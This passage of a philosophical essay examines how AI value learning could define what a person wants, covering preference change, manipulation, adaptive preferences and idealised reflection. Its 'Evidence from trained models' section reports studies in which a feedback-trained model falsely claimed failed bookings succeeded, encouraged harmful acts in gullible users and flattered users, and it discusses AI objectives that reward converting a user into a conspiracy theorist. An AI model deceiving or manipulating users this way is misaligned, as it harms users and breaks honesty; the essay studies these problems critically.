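Pettigrew considers several ways to put the utilities of a person's different selves on a common scale. One rule gives every self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. But under this rule, someone could raise the utility of everything else in her life by imagining worse disasters, which is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi suggested that a person could imagine being each of several people in various situations and rank the results. Pettigrew doubts that this works for selves with very different values, and Paul's claim that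 people can't imagine being a transformed self also counts against it.

He settles on comparing *differences* in utility. Suppose a mother judges that an evening at home with her son is worth more to her now than it would have been before he was born, and that the increase equals how much she used to prefer a week by the sea to a week at work. Her earlier preferences give the size of that older difference, so she can place her present utility for the evening on her old scale. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero point. This is less demanding than measuring how intense her desires are. But she can make the comparison from experience only after becoming a parent, and she then has to remember accurately what she used to value.

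### How much people expect to change

People may be poor judges of such changes. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked people how much they had changed in the past decade, how much they expected to change in the next, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot and would change relatively little in the future. If they remembered their past correctly, a woman asked to describe the parent she would become will probably describe someone too much like her present self.

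Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the evidence for past change relies on people's memories of themselves. The 40-year-olds may exaggerate how different they were at 30, in which case the 30-year-olds' predictions may be accurate. A better test would ask people for a prediction and measure them again ten years later.

In Pettigrew's method, the woman will put the wrong number on her later self if people underestimate future change, and the mother's comparisons will give the wrong scale if people exaggerate past change. The finding also concerns change over a decade in general, so it doesn't show how much having a child changes anyone.

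Even accurate measurements, repeated over a lifetime, wouldn't always show whether a person's *values* had changed. Pettigrew imagines preferring lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. On both days he wants to enjoy his ice cream, and only the flavour he enjoys changes. When a woman comes to put her child before her friends, it is less obvious what she has wanted all along.

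### What the definitions return

Suppose that before her son is born, a woman spends nine free evenings in ten with friends when she could have looked after her sister's children. After he is born, she spends nine in ten with children when she could have seen friends. If a researcher uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit one reward function to an equal number of evenings from each period, she will appear indifferent between friends and children, like the woman with the two bets, even though she wasn't indifferent in either period.

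The researcher could instead describe each situation as including the preferences she has at the time, and give a reward for how well the situation suits them. Her utility is then the sum of these rewards over time. This resembles a view that Pettigrew considers and rejects, on which people's basic values never change. In the worked example, parenthood scores 12 and the alternative scores 9, because the sum does not count her present self's opinions about later years.

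Pettigrew has two objections to this view. He describes a writer who cares a lot about having written a novel, but only until it is finished. She never has what she wants while she wants it, so the sum gives her no reason to write, although it seems rational to work for years towards something she values. His second objection is that the view makes it too easy to justify a change of values. It implies that the young nobleman should give up his ideals if he would be more satisfied with his estate when he is older than he is with his ideals now.

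The researcher could instead fit a separate reward function to each period of the woman's life. This recovers both her preference for friends before the birth and her preference for children after it. But if the periods are very short, every odd choice can count as a new preference rather than a mistake, so he has to assume something about how fast her values change. He also ends up with several functions and no weights for combining them.

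Her behaviour doesn't show how she values being a parent compared with not being one, which is the comparison she most needs. If the researcher added 50 to the reward for every situation in which she is a parent, none of her choices as a parent would change, because she remains one whatever she does and all her options gain equally. The addition would affect only her decision whether to have a child. That decision is therefore the main evidence for how large the addition should be, but it is also the decision she wanted help with.

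Even if she has already decided, her choice shows only the result of her weighing. Pettigrew distinguishes the *local* utilities of each self from the *global* utilities a person uses to decide. If the woman has a child, she may have given her present self a weight of 1/5, with the utilities in the table, or she may have given it a weight of 1/2 and expected to value parenthood at 16. A machine that had to advise her on her next big decision would need to distinguish between these two explanations.

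Kosoy's agency measure uses more information, because it is applied to the woman's policy, which covers what she would do as a parent even if she never becomes one. It fits one utility function over her whole history. Adding a clause such as "if she has a child, the child comes first" takes few extra bits, and with it her care for the child counts as skill. The definition would then probably include the clause and imply that, even at twenty, she wanted any child she might have to come first.

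This fits everything she does, but it leaves out the change in her values. A similar clause could record a religious conversion or the effect of a brain injury, and the definition would not distinguish either from learning to love a child.

The nobleman is harder to fit with a utility function because he works against himself. A function that depends only on who ends up with the land cannot count both his signature and his later pleas to his wife as skilful. If it favours the peasants, the pleas are mistakes, and if it favours his family, the signature was a mistake. The agency measure would favour whichever goal gets the higher score, but it is hard to see why that should settle whether his wife ought to keep her promise.

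## A user whose preferences are changed by the system that learns them

An AI system that learns what its users want can also change what they want, and its training may reward it for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

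### Whose evaluation counts

Standard reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the score also depend on the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same action then has several scores, one for each state she could be in, and someone has to decide which to use.

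In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self if the AI then leaves him alone. Suppose the AI makes this choice once every evening.

| What the AI does | Score from Bob as he was | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
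| Leaves him alone | 10 | −100 |

If each evening's score reflects Bob's preferences at the time, leaving him alone for ten evenings scores 10 × 10 = 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every evening scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, because he hates the first evening and enjoys the rest. Leaving him alone scores higher over two evenings (20 against 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 against 30).

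Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give the AI.

| Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is each evening (*real-time*) | Converts him | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Bob as he is at the end (*final*) | Converts him | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob as he was at the start (*initial*) | Leaves him alone | Disregards later changes of mind |
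| Bob as he would have become without the AI (*natural shifts*) | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on that |
| Bob each evening, but the AI may not alter how he develops (*constrained*) | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Bob this evening, ignoring all later ones (*myopic*) | Leaves him alone, unless he is already converted | Misses delayed harm |
| One version of Bob, chosen as the right one (*privileged*) | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose |
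| Every version of Bob, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI (*ParetoUD*) | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

The first objective adds up scores from two versions of Bob, whose scales may not be comparable, so the total may not show that Bob is better off converted even if each score is right. Bob could try to protect himself by rating the first evening below −800, which would make converting him over ten evenings a loss. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

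Most of the other objectives leave Bob alone but fail in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI could motivate him to. An AI serving his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would dislike every day as a poet. The objective doesn't reward the AI for changing his preferences, but they change as a result of living the life he wanted. The natural-shifts objective has the same result, since he would have kept his ambition without the AI.

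No planning horizon is always safe, either. A system that plans only one evening ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it would show people clickbait, because the gain is immediate and the loss of trust comes later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid the clickbait but would convert Bob.

The cautious objectives fail in a different way, by blocking influence that a person would later welcome. Suppose a woman is lying tired on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue even when she is tired again. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same numbers as Bob's. A rule that requires every version of her to approve would leave her on the couch. The real-time rule would get her up, but because the numbers are the same, it would also turn Bob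 into a conspiracy theorist.

They conclude that even if one choice is right in each case, the mathematical structure may not show which. A fuller description could include whatever distinguishes the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could elicit all of it from people in practice.

Developers already use objectives like these, usually without deliberately choosing them. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained on clicks roughly follows the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

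### Looking only at the past

In superimitation, Kosoy proposes inferring the user's utility function only from the policy the user had before the AI could affect him. If the AI converted Bob tomorrow, the function it serves would stay the same, so the conversion wouldn't make its task easier. Bob also sends the AI no ratings that it could tamper with. But the AI has to work out what he was like before it existed, using traces such as photographs and purchases, which other people could fake or destroy. Supporters of the proposal expect a capable enough AI to reconstruct the past anyway, but nobody has shown how much information survives.

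This resembles the initial objective, but Bob's earlier policy contains more than a list of what he liked at the time. It also specifies what he would do after hearing a good argument or after watching conspiracy videos for a month. Suppose the inferred utility function assigns −100 to showing him conspiracy theories the first time and 100 once he believes them. The AI would then have the same reason to convert him as under the real-time objective, even though it had looked only at his past.

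If Bob used to avoid such videos and worry about friends who watched them, his policy is evidence against that function. But he may never have thought about many of the ways an AI could change him, and his past behaviour would then be little evidence of how he valued those changes.

The snapshot also keeps the effects of earlier influences, such as advertising, a controlling husband or a poor childhood. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He called a preference *adaptive* if it has shifted, without the person intending it, to fit what that person can get. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen's explanation is that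 the widows had learned to expect little, not that they were healthier. A machine that assigned doctors based on these reports would favor the widowers.

Elster suggested that adaptation tends to reverse when the options return, whereas what people learn from experience tends to last. A definition that uses a whole policy could use this difference, because the fox's policy includes what he would do if someone brought him a ladder. If he would climb it and eat the grapes, the definition can count the grapes as something he wants. This test works less well for a woman whose family taught her that university was not for girls, and who would turn down a place if offered one. Her refusal would look the same as that of someone who had considered a degree and preferred to start a business.

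Treating every adapted preference as a mistake would also be wrong. Someone who loses the use of his legs, gives up climbing and comes to love chess has adapted to what he can do, but few people would say that he doesn't really love chess. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences, arguing that it is often rational to act on them. Elster himself distinguished unnoticed adaptation from *character planning*, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. A definition that corrected preferences adapted to poverty but kept the chess player's would need a way to distinguish the two.

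The snapshot can also miss preferences the user develops later. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later question them. Under Kosoy's proposal, his earlier policy might show that he wanted to outgrow them, for instance if he had been reading about how to do so. If he had no such wish at the time, the AI would have no reason to value his recovery, even if he would later be grateful for it.

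Taking a new snapshot of his preferences every year would allow for his recovery. But an AI that expected next year's snapshot to replace its objective might again gain by influencing him, depending on how it valued that replacement, and his new answers would follow a year of its influence. Using the preferences he would have developed without the AI avoids this, but it requires estimating how he would have lived, and he would still have been exposed to advertising.

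### Overriding a preference

Preventing manipulation without ruling out all preference change requires a definition of manipulation. Mindermann and Armstrong offer one based on their division of a person into a planner and a reward function. An AI *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy has high regret, meaning she does much worse by that function than she could.

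Suppose a month in which a woman keeps her money is worth 10 to her, and a month in which she buys a gadget she won't use is worth 2. After an AI shows her manipulative advertisements, she buys one every month. Her regret over a year is 12 × (10 − 2) = 96, so the AI has overridden her reward function. If the advertisements had told her about something she wanted, buying it would have caused no regret.

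But this calculation assumes that we know what she wants. In Mindermann and Armstrong's model, three accounts fit what she does both with and without the advertisements:

- She plans well throughout, and the advertisements changed what she wants.
- The advertisements took away her ability to plan, but by coincidence she now does exactly what her changed reward function recommends.
- She wants what she always wanted, and the advertisements made her act against it.

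The third account is the only one under which the AI has overridden anything. If she planned well throughout and her wants never changed, she wouldn't buy the gadgets, but she does buy them.

Thinking the third account almost certain may not protect her either. Suppose the AI gives it a probability of 99 percent and gives the first account 1 percent. Leaving her alone is worth 100 under both. It could instead give her a new obsession that is very easy to satisfy, worth 2,000 if she now really wants it and 90 by her old standard. The expected value of doing so is

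0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 90 = 109.1,

so it would change her. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this is to be expected when a person isn't fully rational, because the AI can choose whichever new reward function is easiest to maximise.

Their definition also doesn't treat leaving the woman alone as a neutral default. If she loses money through her own mistakes and the AI could have prevented them, the AI counts as having overridden her reward function. Yet it could secretly take control of her spending without overriding that function, provided that it served the function well. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

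### Where a want came from

Some philosophers think whether a want is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman proposed roughly that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and not the product of influences that prevent her from reflecting.

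Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), describes two philosophy professors. Ann is devoted to her work and became so on her own. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers instill Ann's values in Beth overnight, without Beth's knowledge. Beth wakes up eager to work and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

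Frankfurt, who distinguished his addicts only by which desires they sided with, thought that it doesn't matter how a person came to have the desires she identifies with. His view has the advantage of allowing for the fact that nobody chooses their upbringing. Parents give small children values without asking, and if that made the values someone else's, hardly anyone would have values of their own. Mele can reply that a small child has few capacities for the parents to bypass. This reply is harder to apply to a fifteen-year-old, who has some of those capacities and is still influenced by her parents.

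If Mele is right, no definition based only on present behaviour can be enough. From the morning after the brainwashing, Ann and Beth would do the same thing in every situation, so any function whose only input is their behaviour from then on must give the same answer for both.

A definition that covers Beth's whole life can do better because it can include what she would have done if the dean had left her alone. But someone has to decide how to describe the brainwashing. If it counts as something Beth observed, her relaxed life and her hard-working one are two branches of a single policy. If it counts as replacing her with a different program, there are two policies, and an observer has to choose between them. Using Kosoy's snapshot would give the right policy if the AI did the brainwashing, but the wrong one if the dean did it the year before.

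An observer who can see both branches still doesn't know which is legitimate, since the numbers for Bob and the tired woman are identical. Christman's test suggests also looking at another part of a person's policy, namely what she would do if someone told her truthfully how she had come to want something. Bob might be furious to learn that a company had converted him to keep him watching, while the tired woman would probably laugh on learning that her trainer had nudged her for her health. Such reactions would be useful evidence, which a definition could in principle take into account. Beth's reaction would be misleading, though, if her brainwashers had also made her grateful. Christman would discount her gratitude because of how it arose, but the observer would then need to know the history of her gratitude as well as that of her values.

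### Evidence from trained models

Researchers have shown in simulation that training can produce this kind of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. They trained it after each round of conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

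| Setting | What the trained model did |
|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot that he wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encouraged him |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | Claimed that the booking had worked, or tried to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Left out the bad consequences |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion |

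The model behaved well at first in nearly all of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users reward bad advice, and these users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

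Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would respond, so their results can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. The results do show that a model will learn in training to exploit users who reward it. In most of the settings, the model also gains approval without changing the users. The user who is unsure about smoking comes closest to Bob, because the model changes what he decides to do and he then gives better ratings if he enjoyed it. The researchers call that set-up unrealistic.

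A similar problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal keeping sycophancy in check.

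Experiments suggest that flattery from an AI both changes what people want and earns their approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would therefore reward it for making people less willing to repair their relationships.

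People can also deliberately use AI systems to change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Good reasons and misleading claims could change a person's opinion by the same amount, so the size of the change doesn't show whether the person would still approve of it after learning how the AI had persuaded them.

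## Huckleberry Finn and values rejected on reflection

People sometimes act on values they would reject if they thought about them, even when nobody has manipulated them. A manager sorting job applications might interview 9 in 10 qualified applicants with familiar names, but only 6 in 10 equally qualified applicants with foreign ones. He doesn't know he does this and would be ashamed if he found out. It seems natural to treat his considered judgement as what he wants and his sorting as a mistake.

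Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) describes a boy whose considered judgement is worse than his conduct. Huck lives in Missouri, where slavery is legal. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from his owner, and he sincerely believes that he ought to turn Jim in. He sets off in a canoe to do so, and two armed men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says "He's white". Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong out of weakness. A friend who helped him act on his judgement would have helped to send Jim back into slavery.

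### Conscience and sympathy

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck asks himself what Jim's owner ever did to deserve losing Jim, and he is shocked that Jim would steal his own children from a man who has never done Huck any harm. Only a feeling pulls Huck the other way. When Jim calls him his only friend, Huck feels sick and paddles more slowly, but he doesn't think of any argument for helping. If he had spent another hour thinking, he would probably have found more reasons to turn Jim in.

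Bennett recommends checking principles against sympathies without always giving priority to either. Sympathy shouldn't always decide, because a mother may have to hand a screaming child to the doctor, and principles help people behave decently when they are feeling mean or depressed. His example of a man who needed to check his principles is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told his generals that they should stay capable of ordinary feeling and carry out the killings anyway. He had stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to the conflict between his sympathies and his principles, but he acted on his principles.

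The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In her view, he helps Jim because he has come to see him as a person during their journey, though he never puts this into words. Doing the right thing against one's own best judgement is called *inverse akrasia*.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, doubts both readings because of what happens later in the book. When slave hunters capture Jim, Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could free him easily, but they spend three weeks acting out an escape from an adventure story. They fill his cabin with rats and hide a piece of brass in his food that damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it works. Huck had also felt sorry for the man who owned Jim's children, but not for the children themselves. So his sympathies seem to reflect the morality they were supposed to counteract. Clarke suggests that Huck lied to the slave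 hunters because he felt that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. This explains the lie just as well as Arpaly's account does.

### What the definitions return

Inverse reinforcement learning would give the manager a preference for familiar names. His odds of interviewing someone are 9 to 1 for a familiar name and 6 to 4 for a foreign one, so under the noisily rational formula a foreign name lowers an applicant's value to him by

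(ln 9 − ln 1.5) / β, or about 1.8 / β.

Huck's record implies that he wants Jim to be free. Jeon and colleagues' approach can treat statements as evidence, so a designer could correct the result for the manager by giving more weight to what people say they value. But the same weighting would treat Huck's lie as a slip and his remarks about conscience as his preference.

Kosoy's agency measure would probably also attribute the prejudice to the manager, because a prejudice is a simple rule. In an invented example, the goal "hire good colleagues" takes 20 bits to describe, and a policy needs 80 bits to do as well at it as the manager does, so the goal scores the difference, 60. "Hire good colleagues, preferably with familiar names" takes 26 bits to describe, and matching him at it takes 92, so the prejudiced goal scores higher, at 66.

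His policy also covers what he would do if someone showed him the figures. If he would respond by having the names removed from applications, he would be working against the second function, which lowers its score. But the measure averages over everything that might happen to him, so the size of the drop depends on how likely he is to see the figures, and that likelihood seems to have nothing to do with what he wants.

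For Huck, "Jim stays free" would score higher on the measure than "runaways go back to their owners", because a very simple policy of telling the first adult he meets would return Jim more reliably than Huck's policy does. Keeping Jim free takes skill, which Huck shows when he lets the two men believe there is smallpox on the raft. The measure could also help decide between Arpaly's account and Clarke's, which differ on how Huck would treat other people. As Clarke notes, Huck meets about a dozen more slaves after this episode and shows no particular concern for them. A utility function that values Jim's freedom would therefore score higher than one that values everyone's.

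| What serves as the guide | The manager | Huck |
|---|---|---|
| What he does | Prefers familiar names | Wants Jim free |
| What he says after a night's thought | Wants to judge fairly | Wants Jim returned |
| What he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well | Probably wants to judge fairly | Probably wants Jim free |

### Asking a better-informed self

The last row of the table is a rough version of a definition that several philosophers have proposed. Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasoned without error. Michael Smith proposed in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which requires having all relevant true beliefs, having no false ones, and making her desires more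 coherent. David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value for us if we would desire to desire it once we imagined it as fully as possible.

Railton and Smith ask what the better-informed self would want for the actual self, because the two may need different things. Smith discusses a squash player so angry about losing that he wants to hit his opponent. A calm version of him would go over and shake hands. But the actual player might throw a punch if he got that close, so the calm version would want him to leave the court.

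The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that idealising a person's desires can play very different roles in a theory of this kind, and that both critics and defenders have overlooked this. One role is to correct factual mistakes. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. With full information, he would stop caring about its happiness. Another role is to settle conflicts between a person's own attitudes. Carlsmith's Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. More information about the colleague might not resolve the conflict, and it isn't obvious why her wish should override her desire.

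Carlsmith argues that idealisation mostly involves constructing consistent values from inconsistent ones, because he assumes that people don't have a utility function written down in their heads, as a robot might. If a person did have one, we could read it and correct her mistakes about how to maximise it.

### Deliberation as a definition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea as a goal for AI. The AI should act on what humanity would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. It would also take into account how unpredictable and self-contradictory the extrapolation was, and how hard its results would be for people today to understand and accept.

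Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal mathematically precise. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a way to find the right goal instead of specifying the goal. *Indirect decision theory* puts the basic idea as a formula for the utility of a possible world w:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after idealised reflection.

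In Christiano's version, as summarised in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the definition specifies a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which this simulated person spends centuries thinking about what is good. U is whatever utility function the person finally produces. U is well defined even if nobody runs the simulation, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ is definite although nobody can count them. The hope is that an AI could estimate U well enough to act on it.

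Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions. Critics have asked whether the simulated person would become wiser over the centuries, or keep their blind spots, slowly go mad, or develop different values.

In a later version, Christiano relied on what real people conclude after deliberating in safety. At short intervals, such as every hour, each person would judge how much of their value had been lost through the changes in them since the last judgement. The AI's utility would be the product of the shares kept in each interval and a final judgement of how well things went. If each hour preserved 99.9 percent of the value, 1,000 hours would preserve 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If someone replaced the person with an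 accomplice, that hour would score zero, making the whole product zero.

This gives the AI a strong reason not to tamper with people, but may not detect gradual drift. If each self fully approves of the next, the product stays at 100 percent even if the first self would have been horrified by the last. Christiano acknowledged that combining the judgements in this way had many problems.

### When the order matters

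Full information about possible lives would have to include what they are like to live. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could take in all of this and compare the lives fairly. Someone who has travelled the world can't find out what it is like to be Amish and never to have known anything else. If she experiences one life after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end, it isn't clear that she could make sense of them together. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that how a person responds to information depends on her character, which the information may change.

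A choice between two jobs doesn't require anyone to imagine every possible life, so a more modest definition could avoid part of this objection. But order can matter even with very little information. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn him into an egoist. Suppose that full information for this man includes reading the novel and spending a month working in a hospice. Let x be the weight he gives to other people's interests and 1 − x the weight he gives to his own, and suppose that:

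- the month in the hospice moves him halfway towards caring only about others, so x becomes (1 + x) / 2;
- the novel moves him halfway towards caring only about himself, so x becomes x / 2.

He starts at 0.5. Someone then asks whether he would give up a free weekend so that a stranger could have an equally valuable one. He agrees if x is above 0.5.

| Order | x after the first experience | x after both | Does he give up the weekend? |
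|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice, then novel | 0.75 | 0.375 | No |
| Novel, then hospice | 0.25 | 0.625 | Yes |

He has had the same two experiences in both cases. Repeating them doesn't remove the difference. If he keeps alternating, x approaches 2/3 after each month in the hospice and 1/3 after each reading, so the answer depends on which experience he stops after.

If the experiences were evidence about a fact, Bayes' rule would give the same result in either order. A man who gave equal weight to everything he had read or done would also reach the same view in either order. But values needn't change by a rule that ignores order, and a definition that imposed one would need a justification for it.

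Huck's case shows how the same problem could affect Yudkowsky's definition. Huck wishes he were someone with the upbringing and the nerve to turn Jim in. If he first became more like that person, he would paddle ashore and report Jim, but if he first learned more about what slavery does to people, he might wish to be a different kind of person. Yudkowsky added that people's own wishes should guide how the extrapolation works, but Huck's present wishes cause the problem.

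### Whether to trust the result

A person who knew everything relevant might also be very unlike anyone alive. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines. This version can't explain to the present Carlsmith what the machines compute, except that it is a bit like happiness and probably not conscious. The present Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. The galaxy-brained version says this would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether that version has understood something or has just become alien. He notes that dog owners wouldn't usually let a version of their dog with a vastly enlarged brain decide whether to put the dog down.

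Asking what the ideal self would want for the actual self doesn't fully answer this. Sobel suggested that the ideal self, with its superior powers, might see the actual person's life much as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and think the person would be better off dead.

If a definition lets each person choose the process of reflection they trust, some may be undecided, and others would choose a process that kept them ignorant. Using the process a person would choose after reflecting requires already knowing how they should reflect. Checking that people approve of a process after going through it is too weak a test, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might be very glad of the brainwashing. Adding more time and more checks doesn't clearly solve the problem either. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years, he would wonder why it shouldn't be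 a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Different processes might still reach similar conclusions, and Carlsmith thinks they don't have to agree completely to be useful. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake by his own standards. Similarly, reflection could lead the manager to many different conclusions, but few of them would leave him content to reject good applicants because of their names. This reply is less helpful to the man with the novel and the hospice, because his two possible selves disagree about what he wanted to decide.

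Some people argue that one should defer to reflection anyway, because there is much to gain if its results converge and nothing to lose if they don't. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this is true only for people who are unsure of their values. An altruist who is certain that other people matter could lose something he cares about if reflection made him an egoist. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are at most advisers. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self. If Carlsmith is right, some questions about what a person wants have no answer yet for a definition to capture, because the person still has to decide.

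### Whether acting on present values locks in their errors

Kosoy's superimitation would infer a user's goals from their past policy without waiting for centuries of reflection. In 2022, Martín Soto, who had written a summary of the proposal, worried that this could make present moral errors permanent. He granted that it wouldn't do so crudely, since a user's utility function would presumably include leaving many decisions to future generations. But the AI would have to infer this from very messy behaviour, and it might be unable to tell widely shared values from the quirks of one civilisation.

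Kosoy replied that she doesn't think lock-in is a meaningful concern. In her view, if a person wants their moral views to improve, that wish is already part of their utility function, and an AI that served the function would help the person improve those views.

This seems right about the utility function a person has, but the AI would use the one it inferred. Suppose that a list of someone's present values takes 40 bits to describe and that doing as well as they do by those values takes a 150-bit policy, so the list scores 150 − 40 = 110. Adding "but follow whatever I would come to value after good reflection" takes another 15 bits. A woman who seeks out her critics and gives up the views they refute is skilled at this kind of growth. Matching her on the longer function might take a 180-bit policy, so it would score 180 − 55 = 125 and the definition would include her wish. For someone who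 never examines their values, matching might take only 152 bits. The longer function would then score 97, and the definition would leave the wish out.

Huck would probably be in the second group. After lying to the slave hunters, he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do "whichever come handiest at the time". Some of the adults around him would be even harder to help. Clarke describes abolitionists who crossed the river from Illinois to hand out pamphlets, and mobs that tried to stop them and sometimes lynched them. A man in such a mob worked hard to keep the abolitionists' arguments out of his town. The agency measure could count this as skill, which would imply that he wants everyone's views, including his own, to stay as they are.

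Kosoy's reply is stronger where moral errors depend on factual ones. Huck grew up believing that black people suffer less than white people when they are separated from their families, and he is surprised to find that Jim misses his family just as much. If a user's cruelty depends on a belief like this, an AI that kept the user's values and corrected the belief would treat people better. But the AI would have to separate the user's beliefs from their values, and the user's choices may reveal only their combined effect.

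As with the woman who might become a parent, an inferred function can include a change of values without counting it as an improvement. Huck's function might count Jim's children as property before he hears a good argument against slavery, and as people afterwards. An AI that maximised this function would have no particular reason to let him hear the argument.

Kosoy had earlier suggested to Christiano that a definition should give most weight to what people do after long thought. That would help here, but it would bring back the question of how people should think and in what order. Christiano's alternative is for an AI to keep people safe, let them deliberate however they like, and then do what they decide. This settles less in advance, but it requires the AI to protect people for a long time without steering their deliberation. Soto understood Kosoy to be pessimistic about such plans,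 to consider some lock-in inevitable, and to be trying to find the best one available.

Kosoy can reply that a user with no wish to grow morally loses nothing by his own standards when an AI acts on his present values. The harm falls on other people, as it did on Jim's wife and children. That is a good reason not to build an AI that serves only such a user, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong about what he wants.

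## The experience machine and what a utility function is about

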